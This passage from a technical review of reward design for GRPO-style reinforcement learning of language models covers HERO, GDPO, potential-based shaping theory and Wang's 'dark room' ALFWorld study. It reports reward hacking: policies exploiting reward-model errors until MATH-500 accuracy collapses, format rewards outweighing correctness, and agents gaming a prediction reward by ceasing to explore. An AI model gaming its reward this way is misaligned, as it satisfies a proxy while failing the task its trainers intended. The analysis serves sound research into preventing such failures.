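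Tao and colleagues justify the strict separation by measuring how often the reward model mistakes wrong answers for right ones. They collected 750 responses from three models to the HardVerify-Math problems and compared several ways of judging them.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (math_verify in the verl training library) | 68.4% | 0.0% |
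| Reward model, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, score of at least 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, score of at least 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

At a low threshold, the reward model accepts more of the correct answers but also almost half of the wrong ones. At a threshold so strict that it rejects more of the correct answers than the checker does, it still accepts 18% of the wrong ones.

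A model trained on the reward model alone learns to exploit such errors. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy stayed at around 80%.

The main experiments used groups of eight attempts. Tao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it with each reward on three sets of 2,000 problems. They tested the models on four sets of problems with easily checked answers and two sets whose answers GPT-4o had to judge.

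| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Checker only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
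| Half of each | Reward model only | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Half of each | Checker only | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

(The paper's text at one point gives 47.4% as the checker-only score on the hard-to-check tests, but that is the score on the easy ones. The reward-model-only results on all four easy tests are also identical for two different training sets, so one row is probably a copying error.)

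HERO had the best average in every comparison. Its lead was largest after training on easy-to-check problems, where it beat the checker alone by 3.7 points on easy-to-check tests and 9.2 on hard-to-check ones. A second model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, gained only 2.5 and 2.3 points under the same conditions, and it scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4%) than with the checker alone (31.6%).

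The rows for hard-to-check training are the most relevant to all-failed groups. Tao and colleagues chose these problems by generating solutions and keeping the problems whose solutions the checker rejected. Some of those solutions were correct answers in an awkward format, but others were probably wrong. Training on these problems with the checker alone made the model slightly worse on the easy tests, while HERO improved it by 8.6 points. But HERO beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 points on the easy tests and 2.8 on the hard ones. Given HERO's design, a small lead is expected, since only the reward model ranks the attempts in an all-failed group and the separation between the two ranges has no effect.

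Some of HERO's gain may also come from recognizing correct answers that the checker rejects, rather than from ranking answers that are actually wrong. Tao and colleagues replaced the checker with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that judged each answer right or wrong. With the mixed training set, this binary reward reached 58.0% on the easy tests and 63.3% on the hard ones, within a point of HERO on both. With the easy-to-check set, it reached 58.1% and 62.5%, clearly below HERO.

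When every attempt in a group fails, the reward model has to rank better failures above worse ones, and its ability to do this is largely untested. On attempts from one training step, it ranked a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one in the same group 79% of the time on average, but that only measures how well it separates correct attempts from incorrect ones.

### Stretching small differences

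HERO's rescaling ignores how much the reward-model scores differ. With α = 0.05, three failed attempts with scores of −3.10, −3.05 and −3.00 would get rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, which cover the full range even though the scores are almost equal. Scores of −8, −3 and 2 would give the same rewards.

A per-problem weight partly corrects this. HERO multiplies every reward in the group by

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

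where σ is the standard deviation of the group's reward-model scores and σ̄ is a running average of it. The paper's main text gives 0.5 and 2 as the limits and 5 for the slope k, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. With the main text's values and a running average of 1, the nearly tied group gets a weight of about 0.51 and the widely spread group about 2. The rewards then range from −0.026 to 0.026 in the first group and from −0.10 to 0.10 in the second. The weight therefore shrinks negligible differences but cannot remove them, whereas Deng and colleagues' filter would discard such a group altogether.

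This correction would fail if HERO divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, because w would cancel as λ does. The three nearly tied attempts would get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, whatever the value of w.

A reader raised this problem in an online discussion of *Hybrid Reinforcement*, and an author replied that the team had removed the normalization during training but forgotten to mention it. The version published in 2026 still doesn't mention the removal, so anyone who follows the paper using standard GRPO would be using a different method from the team's. If only the mean is subtracted, the largest advantage in the failed group is 0.05 before weighting, while a single success among eight attempts would get about 0.83, roughly 17 times as much.

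The reported effect of the weight is consistent with the author's reply. Adding the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. If the weight had cancelled out, any difference would have been due to chance. But the gain on HardVerify-Math is only nine or ten problems out of 250, with one response to each, so this result alone would not settle whether the weight cancels out.

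### Which range matters, and how wide should it be?

Tao and colleagues also tested the two ranges separately, using the easy-to-check training problems.

| Attempts ranked by the reward model | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Right attempts only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Ranking the wrong attempts helped about twice as much as ranking the right ones, which is encouraging for the use of dense rewards on failures. But the ranking covered wrong attempts in mixed groups as well as in all-failed ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the all-failed groups, which would otherwise have given no signal.

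The best width depended on the training problems. The next table gives accuracy on the easy-to-check tests, followed by accuracy on HardVerify-Math.

| Training problems | Width 0.05 | Width 0.1 | Width 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 62.0%, 73.2% | 60.3%, 69.8% | 59.4%, 68.6% |
| Half easy, half hard | 56.4%, 68.8% | 58.8%, 71.4% | 58.1%, 69.6% |

Tao and colleagues suggest that wider ranges help when many groups are uniform, because the reward model then supplies more of the signal. Under mean-only centering, doubling α doubles the size of the update from an all-failed group, so the pattern is plausible. But the differences are too small for one run at each setting to establish it.

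### Normalizing each reward separately

HERO limits the extra score before adding it to the correctness reward. *GDPO* instead normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A = w₁ · (r − mean(r)) / std(r) + w₂ · (s − mean(s)) / std(s)

GDPO then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. It is designed to keep information that GRPO loses by adding the rewards before normalizing them. When one of two attempts earns neither of two binary rewards, GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives that attempt twice as much advantage for earning both rewards as for earning one.

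When every attempt in a group fails, the correctness part is zero and only the similarity score remains. With w₂ = 0.1, similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 give sums of −0.14, 0, 0 and 0.14. The weight is applied after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it does not cancel within the group as λ does in ordinary GRPO. As with *TRiMS*, the weight still limits the score's influence after the batch step, unless every group in the batch fails.

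Separate normalization can also rank a wrong attempt above a correct one. Suppose the first two of four attempts are correct and the scores are 0.40, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.43. With equal weights, the normalized correctness and scores add up to 0.18, 1.00, −1.82 and 0.63. The wrong fourth attempt ranks above the correct first one because of a 0.03 difference in a score that might be mostly noise.

A small enough weight on the extra reward, w₂, keeps a wrong attempt from outranking a right one. After normalization, the correctness values of a right and a wrong attempt differ by at least 2, while the extra-reward scores of two attempts in a group of G can differ by at most √(2G). If correctness has a weight of 1, any w₂ below √(2/G) is therefore small enough. This limit is 0.5 for groups of 8 and about 0.35 for groups of 16.

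GDPO outperformed GRPO both with and without the division in the tool-calling experiment. With GDPO, the 1.5B model reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, about 3 and 4 percentage points more than with ordinary GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train a search agent. A later section describes the results of separate normalization in another kind of agent training.

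GDPO was less successful at using weights to control which reward took priority. When a 7B model trained on mathematics with a second reward for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens, reducing that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. A clear change appeared only at 0.25. The length reward was so much easier to earn than the correctness reward that training favored it at almost any weight.

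Giving the length reward only to correct responses raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the reward's weight also had a steadier effect. However, a group in which every attempt fails then gets no signal from the extra reward. That is desirable for length, since a short wrong answer is no closer to a solution than a long one. A score that measures real progress would lose its main purpose under this rule, because it is meant to provide a signal when every attempt fails.

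### Fading the bonus out

A trainer can also let the extra reward guide early training and then withdraw it, so that the final steps reward only correctness:

R = r + λ(1 − t/T) · s

Here t is the current training step and T is the last one. Under mean-only centering, the effect in an all-failed group shrinks steadily. Under GRPO, it hardly shrinks until the last step, because GRPO's division cancels the fading factor along with λ. In the example with similarities from 0.2 to 0.6, an initial λ of 0.1 and a run of 500 steps, the advantages are still about 97% of their original size at step 499, then drop to zero at step 500. In mixed groups, the schedule reduces the bonus gradually.

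The schedule also depends on time rather than progress. If the model still can't solve a problem when the bonus ends, that problem goes back to giving no signal, even if the score was bringing the model closer to a solution.

*Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a linear fade, but for a different kind of bonus. Its method, ICPO, gives the model one extra attempt at each problem, with a worked example of another problem in the prompt. If this guided attempt is correct, it replaces one of the eight ordinary attempts. A variant adds a bonus of 1 − t/T to the reward for a correct guided attempt, which therefore falls from 2 at the start of training to 1 at the end. A wrong guided attempt earns nothing, so the bonus cannot help on problems where the guided attempt also fails.

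Because ICPO divides by the standard deviation, the bonus also has no effect on the problems where guidance matters most, those where only the guided attempt succeeds. If it is the only success among eight attempts, its advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 2. The bonus changes the advantages only when ordinary attempts also succeed, and it then reduces the advantage of those successes. With three ordinary successes and four failures, the full bonus raises the guided attempt's advantage from 1 to 1.98 and lowers that of each ordinary success from 1 to 0.54.

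Adding this bonus had mixed results. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 52.5% to 51.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 65.7% to 65.0% for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 53.2% to 53.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On three tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 57.1% to 59.7% for the 1.7B model and from 74.3% to 75.3% for the 8B model. The 1.7B model improved only on GPQA-Diamond, and its scores on the other two tests fell slightly. Huang and colleagues compared the fading bonus with no bonus but not with a constant one, so their experiments don't show whether the fading helped.

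## When does an added reward leave the intended goal unchanged?

Since 1999, researchers have known how to add a reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But when every attempt fails, such a reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A small bonus for better failed attempts does provide a signal, and the best possible response is still a correct one. This weaker guarantee is of little use on problems the model rarely solves, because training may never reach the best response.

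### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch the ball, back away and touch it again, without trying to win.

In a 1998 bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simple numerical example of this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever does better than one that finishes. If each backward move also loses 3, the same loop loses 2 points and the agent heads for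 the goal.

In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the general requirement is that the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that meets this requirement. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. An action a that leads from s to s′ then earns

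F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding F does not change which policies are optimal, even if Φ is a poor guide to the goal.

The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action:

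Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the same equation for the task with F added, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) is the value of action a in that task. Subtracting Φ(s) changes the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the values of any other policy shift in the same way, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

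Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy unless the trainer knows more about the task. For a particular task, a wider set of changes is safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes it.

An added reward that leaves the goal unchanged can still speed up learning. If Φ(s) is the highest total reward achievable from state s, the agent only has to look one step ahead to find the best action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent which learns Q-values makes the same updates whether it receives F or starts with Q-values based on Φ. GRPO keeps no value estimates for Φ to initialize, so it cannot benefit in this way.

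### The potential at the end of an attempt

If an attempt takes T steps, the extra rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Here F_t is the extra reward at step t. The potentials of the states between the first and last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Φ(s_0) is the same for every attempt at a problem, but the final state depends on what the agent did, so γ^T Φ(s_T) can still be larger for one outcome than another.

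Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible final states. The first earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong one whenever γ is above about 0.1. To prevent this, the trainer has to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops. That includes attempts cut off by a time limit, which for a language model would be a limit on tokens. (Without discounting, any constant shared by all final states also works.)

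The condition that final states have zero potential matters for language models because each complete response is a different final state. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that under this condition, the shaped objective equals the task objective minus a constant, though its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also requires zero potential in final states.

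*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the discount in F must match the one used to total the rewards. Suppose F uses γ = 0.99, but the trainer sums the rewards without discounting. Each intermediate state then lowers the total by 0.01 times its potential. With potentials of 0.5, a 100-step attempt loses about 0.5, half the value of a correct answer, and longer attempts lose more.

Adding a weighted similarity score λs(y) for a finished response to the reward violates the end condition, because it is equivalent to using a potential of zero at the start and λs(y) at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) argues that its shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under GRPO, but the total shaping reward it derives equals the bonus of the final response. The potential-based theorem does not support this claim unless that bonus is the same for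 every response. Such a bonus can have at most the weaker guarantee described below.

### Why the safe form gives no signal

Suppose two failed attempts start from a potential of 0.2. One reaches a promising state with a potential of 0.9, so it gains 0.7 and then loses 0.9 when it ends. The other only reaches 0.3, so it gains 0.1 and then loses 0.3. The added reward totals −0.2 for both attempts.

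GRPO normally scores each response once, by its total reward. If the final potential is zero, potential-based shaping therefore shifts every reward in the group by the same amount. *Shop-R1* (2025) shows that such a shift leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. A group in which every response fails still gives no update, and a mixed group gives the same update as it would without shaping.

A trainer can instead weight each step by the rewards that come after it. If G_t is the discounted task reward from step t onwards, the shaping changes the weight of that step from G_t to

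G_t − Φ(s_t)

This makes Φ(s_t) a baseline. It depends on the situation before the action but not on the action itself, so its effect on the gradient averages to zero:

E[ Φ(s) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ] = Φ(s) · ∇ Σ π_θ(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

Suppose the model chooses step a 70% of the time and step b 30%. Slightly increasing its preference for a raises log π by 0.3 per unit when it chooses a and lowers it by 0.7 when it chooses b. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

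In an all-failed group, the weights −Φ(s_t) are usually not zero, so the parameters do move. But over many groups, these movements average out to the gradient the model would have received without shaping. That gradient is

∇p = p · E[ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) | y is correct ]

When the success rate p is one in a million, this is almost nothing. **A reward that consistently moves the model in some other direction on all-failed groups therefore changes the objective.** No choice of potential avoids this, because keeping the objective exactly the same requires keeping the average update the same, and a useful signal would have to change that update.

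Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards are potential differences that do provide a signal, because a promising early step keeps its gain even if later steps lose it. This changes the average update, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the intended goal stays unchanged.

Giving every attempt in a failed group the same negative advantage, as He, Sun and colleagues did, is different. If the advantage is −c, the average update per attempt is

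c(1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p

The average update points towards a higher success rate, because making failed groups less likely is the same as making success more likely. This changes how much each problem counts but not what the model should do on it. When the success rate p is tiny, the average update is tiny too, and any single update is almost entirely noise.

### A bonus smaller than the value of success

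An added reward can change the objective without changing which response is best. With a score between 0 and 1 and a weight λ below 1, every correct response still earns more than every wrong one. HERO's separate score ranges have the same effect. The added reward may still determine which correct response is best.

A limit on the added reward must apply to the total over the whole attempt. A bonus of 0.1 at each of 50 steps can add up to 5, far more than the reward for a correct answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts the agent prefers.

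The guarantee is also weaker for policies than for single responses. A model can't simply choose the best response; it produces many responses with different probabilities, and its parameters limit which combinations it can learn. Let J be a policy's success rate and S its average score between 0 and 1. If π* has the highest success rate the model can reach and π_λ has the highest combined reward, then

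J(π_λ) + λS(π_λ) ≥ J(π*) + λS(π*)

The two scores differ by at most 1, so π_λ's success rate is at most λ below the best reachable rate. With λ = 0.1, a model that could have reached 90% will still reach at least 80%. But on a problem where the best reachable rate is 5%, the model could fail every time and still be within this bound.

### Why training may not reach a correct answer

Even if the best reachable policy solves the problem, training can favor an approach that never does, because it moves in small steps from what the model does now. Suppose approach A never succeeds but earns an average similarity score of 0.9. Approach B succeeds 5% of the time, has an average score of 0.3, and would succeed far more often with practice. With λ = 0.1, A earns 0.09 on average and B earns 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Training then favors A, so the model gets less practice at B. B would need a success rate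 above 6% to overtake A.

The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update can raise similarity on some problems while lowering success on others. Suppose a model never solves 90% of its training problems, and an update raises its similarity score on them by 0.5. With λ = 0.1, that adds 0.045 to the average reward. If the same update lowers the success rate on the other 10% by 40 percentage points, that subtracts 0.04, so the average reward still rises by 0.005 even though the model has become worse at the only problems it could solve.

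GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the guarantee further. When every attempt in a group fails, this division cancels λ, so keeping the bonus below 1 no longer ensures that correctness on one problem counts for more than similarity on another. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this cancellation.

### Format rewards on hard problems

Many trainers give a small reward for answers in the required format. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyze what this does to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Suppose a well-formatted response earns b and a correct answer earns a further a. If P_c is the share of correct responses and P_f the share of well-formatted ones, the average update is the sum of two pulls:

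- a · P_c times the pull towards reasoning that leads to correct answers
- b · P_f times the pull towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers

With a = 0.9 for correctness and b = 0.1 for format, the reward for correctness is nine times as large. But if 1% of responses are correct and 90% are well formatted, multiplying each reward by its frequency gives weights of 0.009 and 0.09, so format has ten times the weight of correctness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that on hard problems with an easy format, the model will tend to exploit the format reward. Giving well-formatted wrong answers a negative reward does not help by itself, because only the differences between rewards matter.

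These weights exaggerate the danger once the model has mostly learned the format. By then, the reasoning that leads to a well-formatted answer is almost the same as the model's usual reasoning, so the format reward changes it little. In a simple model where a separate parameter controls each rate, the effect of a reward is proportional to P(1 − P). The format and correctness terms are then both about 0.009 in the example. If only half the responses were well formatted, the format term would be 0.025, almost three times the correctness term. The format reward therefore distracts the most while the model is still learning the format.

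To remove the imbalance, Zhou and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the corresponding rate:

R = (a / P_c) · [correct] + (b / P_f) · [well formatted]

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two pulls then have weights a and b, however hard the problem is. But in practice, the trainer estimates P_c and P_f from the attempts. If every attempt fails, the estimate of P_c is zero, no attempt earns the enlarged reward for correctness, and only the format reward remains.

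If at least one attempt succeeds, the correctness rewards average exactly a over the group, and otherwise they average zero. The average weight on correct reasoning is therefore a times the chance of at least one success. For groups of 8 and a success rate of 1%, that is 0.9 × 7.7%, or about 0.07, which is much higher than 0.009 but still below the format weight of 0.1. With groups of 64, it rises to about 0.43. The correction therefore helps only on problems the model occasionally solves. The paper derives this reward mathematically, but its main experiments test a different training method.

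In the same analysis, GRPO with binary rewards weights the pull towards correct reasoning by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This weight is 0.1 for a success rate of 1% and 1 for a rate of 50%, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors easier problems. Their result agrees with Bay and Yearick's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), even though that weight grows as p falls below one half, because Bay and Yearick weight the gain in the success rate itself, which is p times the pull.

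### When the model can influence the potential

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko later showed that the potential can change over time without changing the best policy, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this result to keep improving its potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends freezing the potential because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential and the policy change together.

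An added reward based on a changing potential leaves the intended goal unchanged only if what the agent gains on entering a state still cancels what it loses on leaving. Suppose the agent enters a state when its potential is 0.5, and the trainer raises that potential to 0.7 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 0.5 and then loses 0.7, for a net loss of 0.2. A trainer using GRPO can avoid this by scoring each complete attempt with one frozen copy of the potential.

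If the potential depends on the action, it can change how actions rank. The value of an action becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so different actions can lose different amounts. Extensions of the theorem allow such potentials, but the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action, which ordinary GRPO does not do.

Wang's prediction reward resembles potential-based shaping but has this problem. At each step, the model predicts what it will observe next, and Φ_t measures the prediction's accuracy. The reward is λ(Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)), so the total is λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which can never exceed λ. But Φ_0 and Φ_T both depend on the model's predictions, so it can raise the total by making a poor first prediction and a good last one, whether or not it completes the task. Because the total depends on the model's choices, the 1999 theorem does not apply.

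## How did one small prediction reward ruin training?

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang trained language-model agents to play a household game and gave them extra reward for predicting what they would see next. This extra reward could add up to at most 1% of the reward for winning. Yet under ordinary GRPO, every run that kept it until the end produced agents that could predict almost everything they would see but almost never won.

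### The experiment

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent completes household tasks, such as finding a knife and putting it on a side table. At each of up to 50 steps, the agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses an action. It earned a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and lost 0.1 for each invalid action.

At every step, the model also predicted its next location, whether it would see any objects there, and the state of any container. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the next observation. The extra reward was the change in that score since the previous step, multiplied by λ = 0.1.

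Wang used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each update used eight tasks with four attempts at each, and most runs lasted 150 updates. The study has 74 training runs, including variations and runs in two other environments, though three were unfinished at publication. Wang preregistered predictions by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one before the run finished. Some were wrong, including the prediction that training would take longest to fail with the largest model.

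The runs used a quarter of the usual training budget for this game, which is enough to compare them with each other, but no run with the prediction reward used the full budget. With more attempts per update and more successes to learn from, the agents might have collapsed later or not at all.

### Why the limit on the total gave no protection

Over a whole attempt, rises and falls in the score cancel, so the extra rewards can change the total by at most λ, or 0.1. (The abstract of Wang's July version called the reward "potential-based", but the revised paper accepts that the shaping theorem does not cover it.)

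GRPO did not use that total, because the training code normalized rewards across all the individual steps in a group. Suppose four failed attempts last 50 steps each. In two of them, the prediction score rises by 1 at one step and falls by 1 at another, and otherwise stays the same. The extra rewards in every attempt add up to zero, so normalizing the totals for whole attempts would give no signal. But pooling all 200 steps gives two rewards of +0.1, two of −0.1 and 196 zeros. Their standard deviation is about 0.014, so the four nonzero steps get advantages of about +7 and −7.

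In the real runs, positive and negative advantages in all-failed groups reached magnitudes between 5 and 9. Normalizing across four whole attempts could not have produced an advantage with a magnitude of 2.

### How the agents ended up in the dark room

Wang describes a loop that feeds itself:

1. The untrained agent fails most tasks, so many groups fail entirely. The steps in those groups differ only in their prediction rewards and invalid-action penalties.
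2. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into large advantages.
3. The update favors steps whose outcome the model predicted well. Entering an unfamiliar room tends to lower the prediction score, so the update discourages it even if the task requires it.
4. The agent explores less and solves fewer tasks, so more groups fail and the prediction reward controls more of the training.

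The 4B and 8B models improved at first, reaching success rates of 34.4% and 40.6% within 25 updates, but then declined. Success rates first reached zero at update 30 for the 1.7B model, 85 for the 4B model and 65 for the 8B model. By the end, prediction accuracy was 100% and every game ran to the 50-step limit.

In a replay, the collapsed 1.7B model visited an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. It looked better on invalid actions, which made up only 0.5% of its actions, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to minimize surprise: why don't people sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

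The loop also shows up in the share of groups in which every attempt failed. In a run with groups of eight, this share rose from between 50% and 60% to 100% and stayed there, while in the healthy baseline it fell to about 25%. Larger groups did not reliably help. With the same total number of attempts, success reached zero at update 85 with groups of 4, update 135 with groups of 8, and update 80 with groups of 16.

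Wang switched a collapsed 4B model to mean-only centering after it had failed every game for 70 updates, but it still won no test games after another 50 updates. The agent had no successes to learn from, and because its predictions were already perfect, the prediction reward no longer varied either.

### A tenfold smaller reward

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ when the prediction reward dominates, so a smaller reward should not prevent the collapse. Wang tested this on the 4B model.

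| λ | Largest advantages in all-failed groups | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |

All three runs collapsed, as the algebra predicts, but the collapse at λ = 0.01 is harder to explain because no single prediction reward could exceed 0.01, while the penalty for an invalid action was still 0.1. Two invalid actions in 200 steps would spread the rewards about as much as the strongest possible prediction signal. The prediction reward could therefore have dominated only in groups with almost no invalid actions.

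Wang acknowledges that the sweep cannot separate the two effects, since λ also has no influence when penalties dominate, and the training code did not record how much each effect contributed. The best evidence that the penalties were not the cause is that the baseline runs had the same penalties and never collapsed.

### What the controls isolate

The 4B model was the main test case. The middle column below averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. The last column comes from a separate test of the final model on 140 games, which Wang ran for only some of the controls.

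| Training | Last six checks | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward (baseline) | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Mean-only centering, with the reward | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-only centering, without the reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Reward kept, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Reward normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Random scores instead of prediction scores | 23.4% | not tested |
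| Reward withdrawn early | 40.1% | not tested |

Mean-only centering changes a single setting and raises success from 1.0% to 51.6%. This is the strongest evidence that the collapse requires division by the standard deviation. Predicting observations apparently wasn't useful even once it had become harmless, since success was slightly higher in the run without the reward.

**Dropping all-failed groups** keeps the division but removes the groups in which the prediction reward had the most influence. This also prevented the collapse, although it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each update. Wang calls it a partial rescue because success ended ten points below the baseline. But the gap was two points on the 140-game test, so filtering may have lowered success very little.

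**Separate normalization**, as in GDPO, tests whether limiting the size of the prediction reward's contribution is enough. It prevented the collapse but reduced success, and a second run also fell below its baseline on the 140-game test (32.1% against 40.7%). The prediction reward contributed only about 0.07 to the advantage, less than the 0.098 that did no harm under mean-only centering. Separate normalization probably did harm because it still enlarges tiny differences in prediction accuracy, so the incentive to predict better does not weaken as those differences shrink.

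When **random scores** with the same variance replaced the real ones, the model could not influence the extra reward. Success fell by about half but never stayed at zero. So amplified noise can do serious damage, but the full collapse seems to require a score that the model can learn to raise.

With **early withdrawal**, the reward faded to zero during the initial improvement, before the decline began, and the run survived. A slower fade did not help, because the decline had already started when λ was still about 0.068. This is consistent with λ cancelling out.

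Most of these controls are single runs, so only the large differences are reliable. Three baseline runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) scored 49.5%, 39.1% and 51.6% in the training checks. Early withdrawal and the filtered run both fall within that range. The collapse is much better supported, by eleven runs across different model sizes, values of λ, group sizes and environments.

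### Does the collapse occur elsewhere?

Wang also tried training rules other than GRPO. GiGPO, which forms additional groups from individual steps but still divides by their standard deviation, collapsed. Three rules that do not divide by a group's standard deviation avoided collapse. PPO, which uses a learned network called a critic as its baseline, ended at 37.5%, RLOO at 40.6%, and REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, at 48.4%. These are single runs, but they point to the same cause as the mean-only result.

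The prediction reward can ruin training even when a group's attempts do not all fail, as it did on WebShop, a simulated online store. WebShop's task reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a purchase matches the request, so attempts rarely all get the same reward. With a small catalog, GRPO ended at 60.4% success without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it, while mean-only centering with the prediction reward reached 59.4%. With the full catalog, the prediction reward cut success from 29.2% to 0.5%. The collapse depends on whether the extra reward varies more than the task reward within a group. An all-failed group is the extreme case because its task reward does not vary at all.

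In a third environment, a synthetic game with hidden rules, the prediction reward may have helped. A 1.7B model trained with the reward and mean-only centering succeeded 34.3% of the time when the predicted features carried about half of the information about the game's state, compared with 10.7% for a model trained without the reward. But the second model used ordinary GRPO, so some of the difference could come from the change in normalization.

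The study has a single author and uses one family of models and one kind of prediction. Yu provides some independent evidence, because training also collapsed there on mathematics problems, with a different reward and model. Yu also tested DAPO's training code, which can filter out groups whose attempts all have the same score and lets the user choose which score to compare. When Yu used the combined reward, all-failed groups passed the filter because their attempts differed in length, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% in 40 updates. When Yu used correctness alone, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%. A trainer who wants to drop all-failed groups therefore needs to identify them by the checker's verdict.

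### A warning criterion and its exceptions

Wang proposes a general rule for recognizing dangerous rewards. Under division by the standard deviation, an extra reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups during the period when it dominates the advantages. For a complete collapse, the model must also be able to influence the score. Three other rewards tested the rule on the 4B model:

- **Stated confidence.** The model earned more for reporting higher confidence. It reported high confidence almost immediately, the variation disappeared, and training did not collapse.
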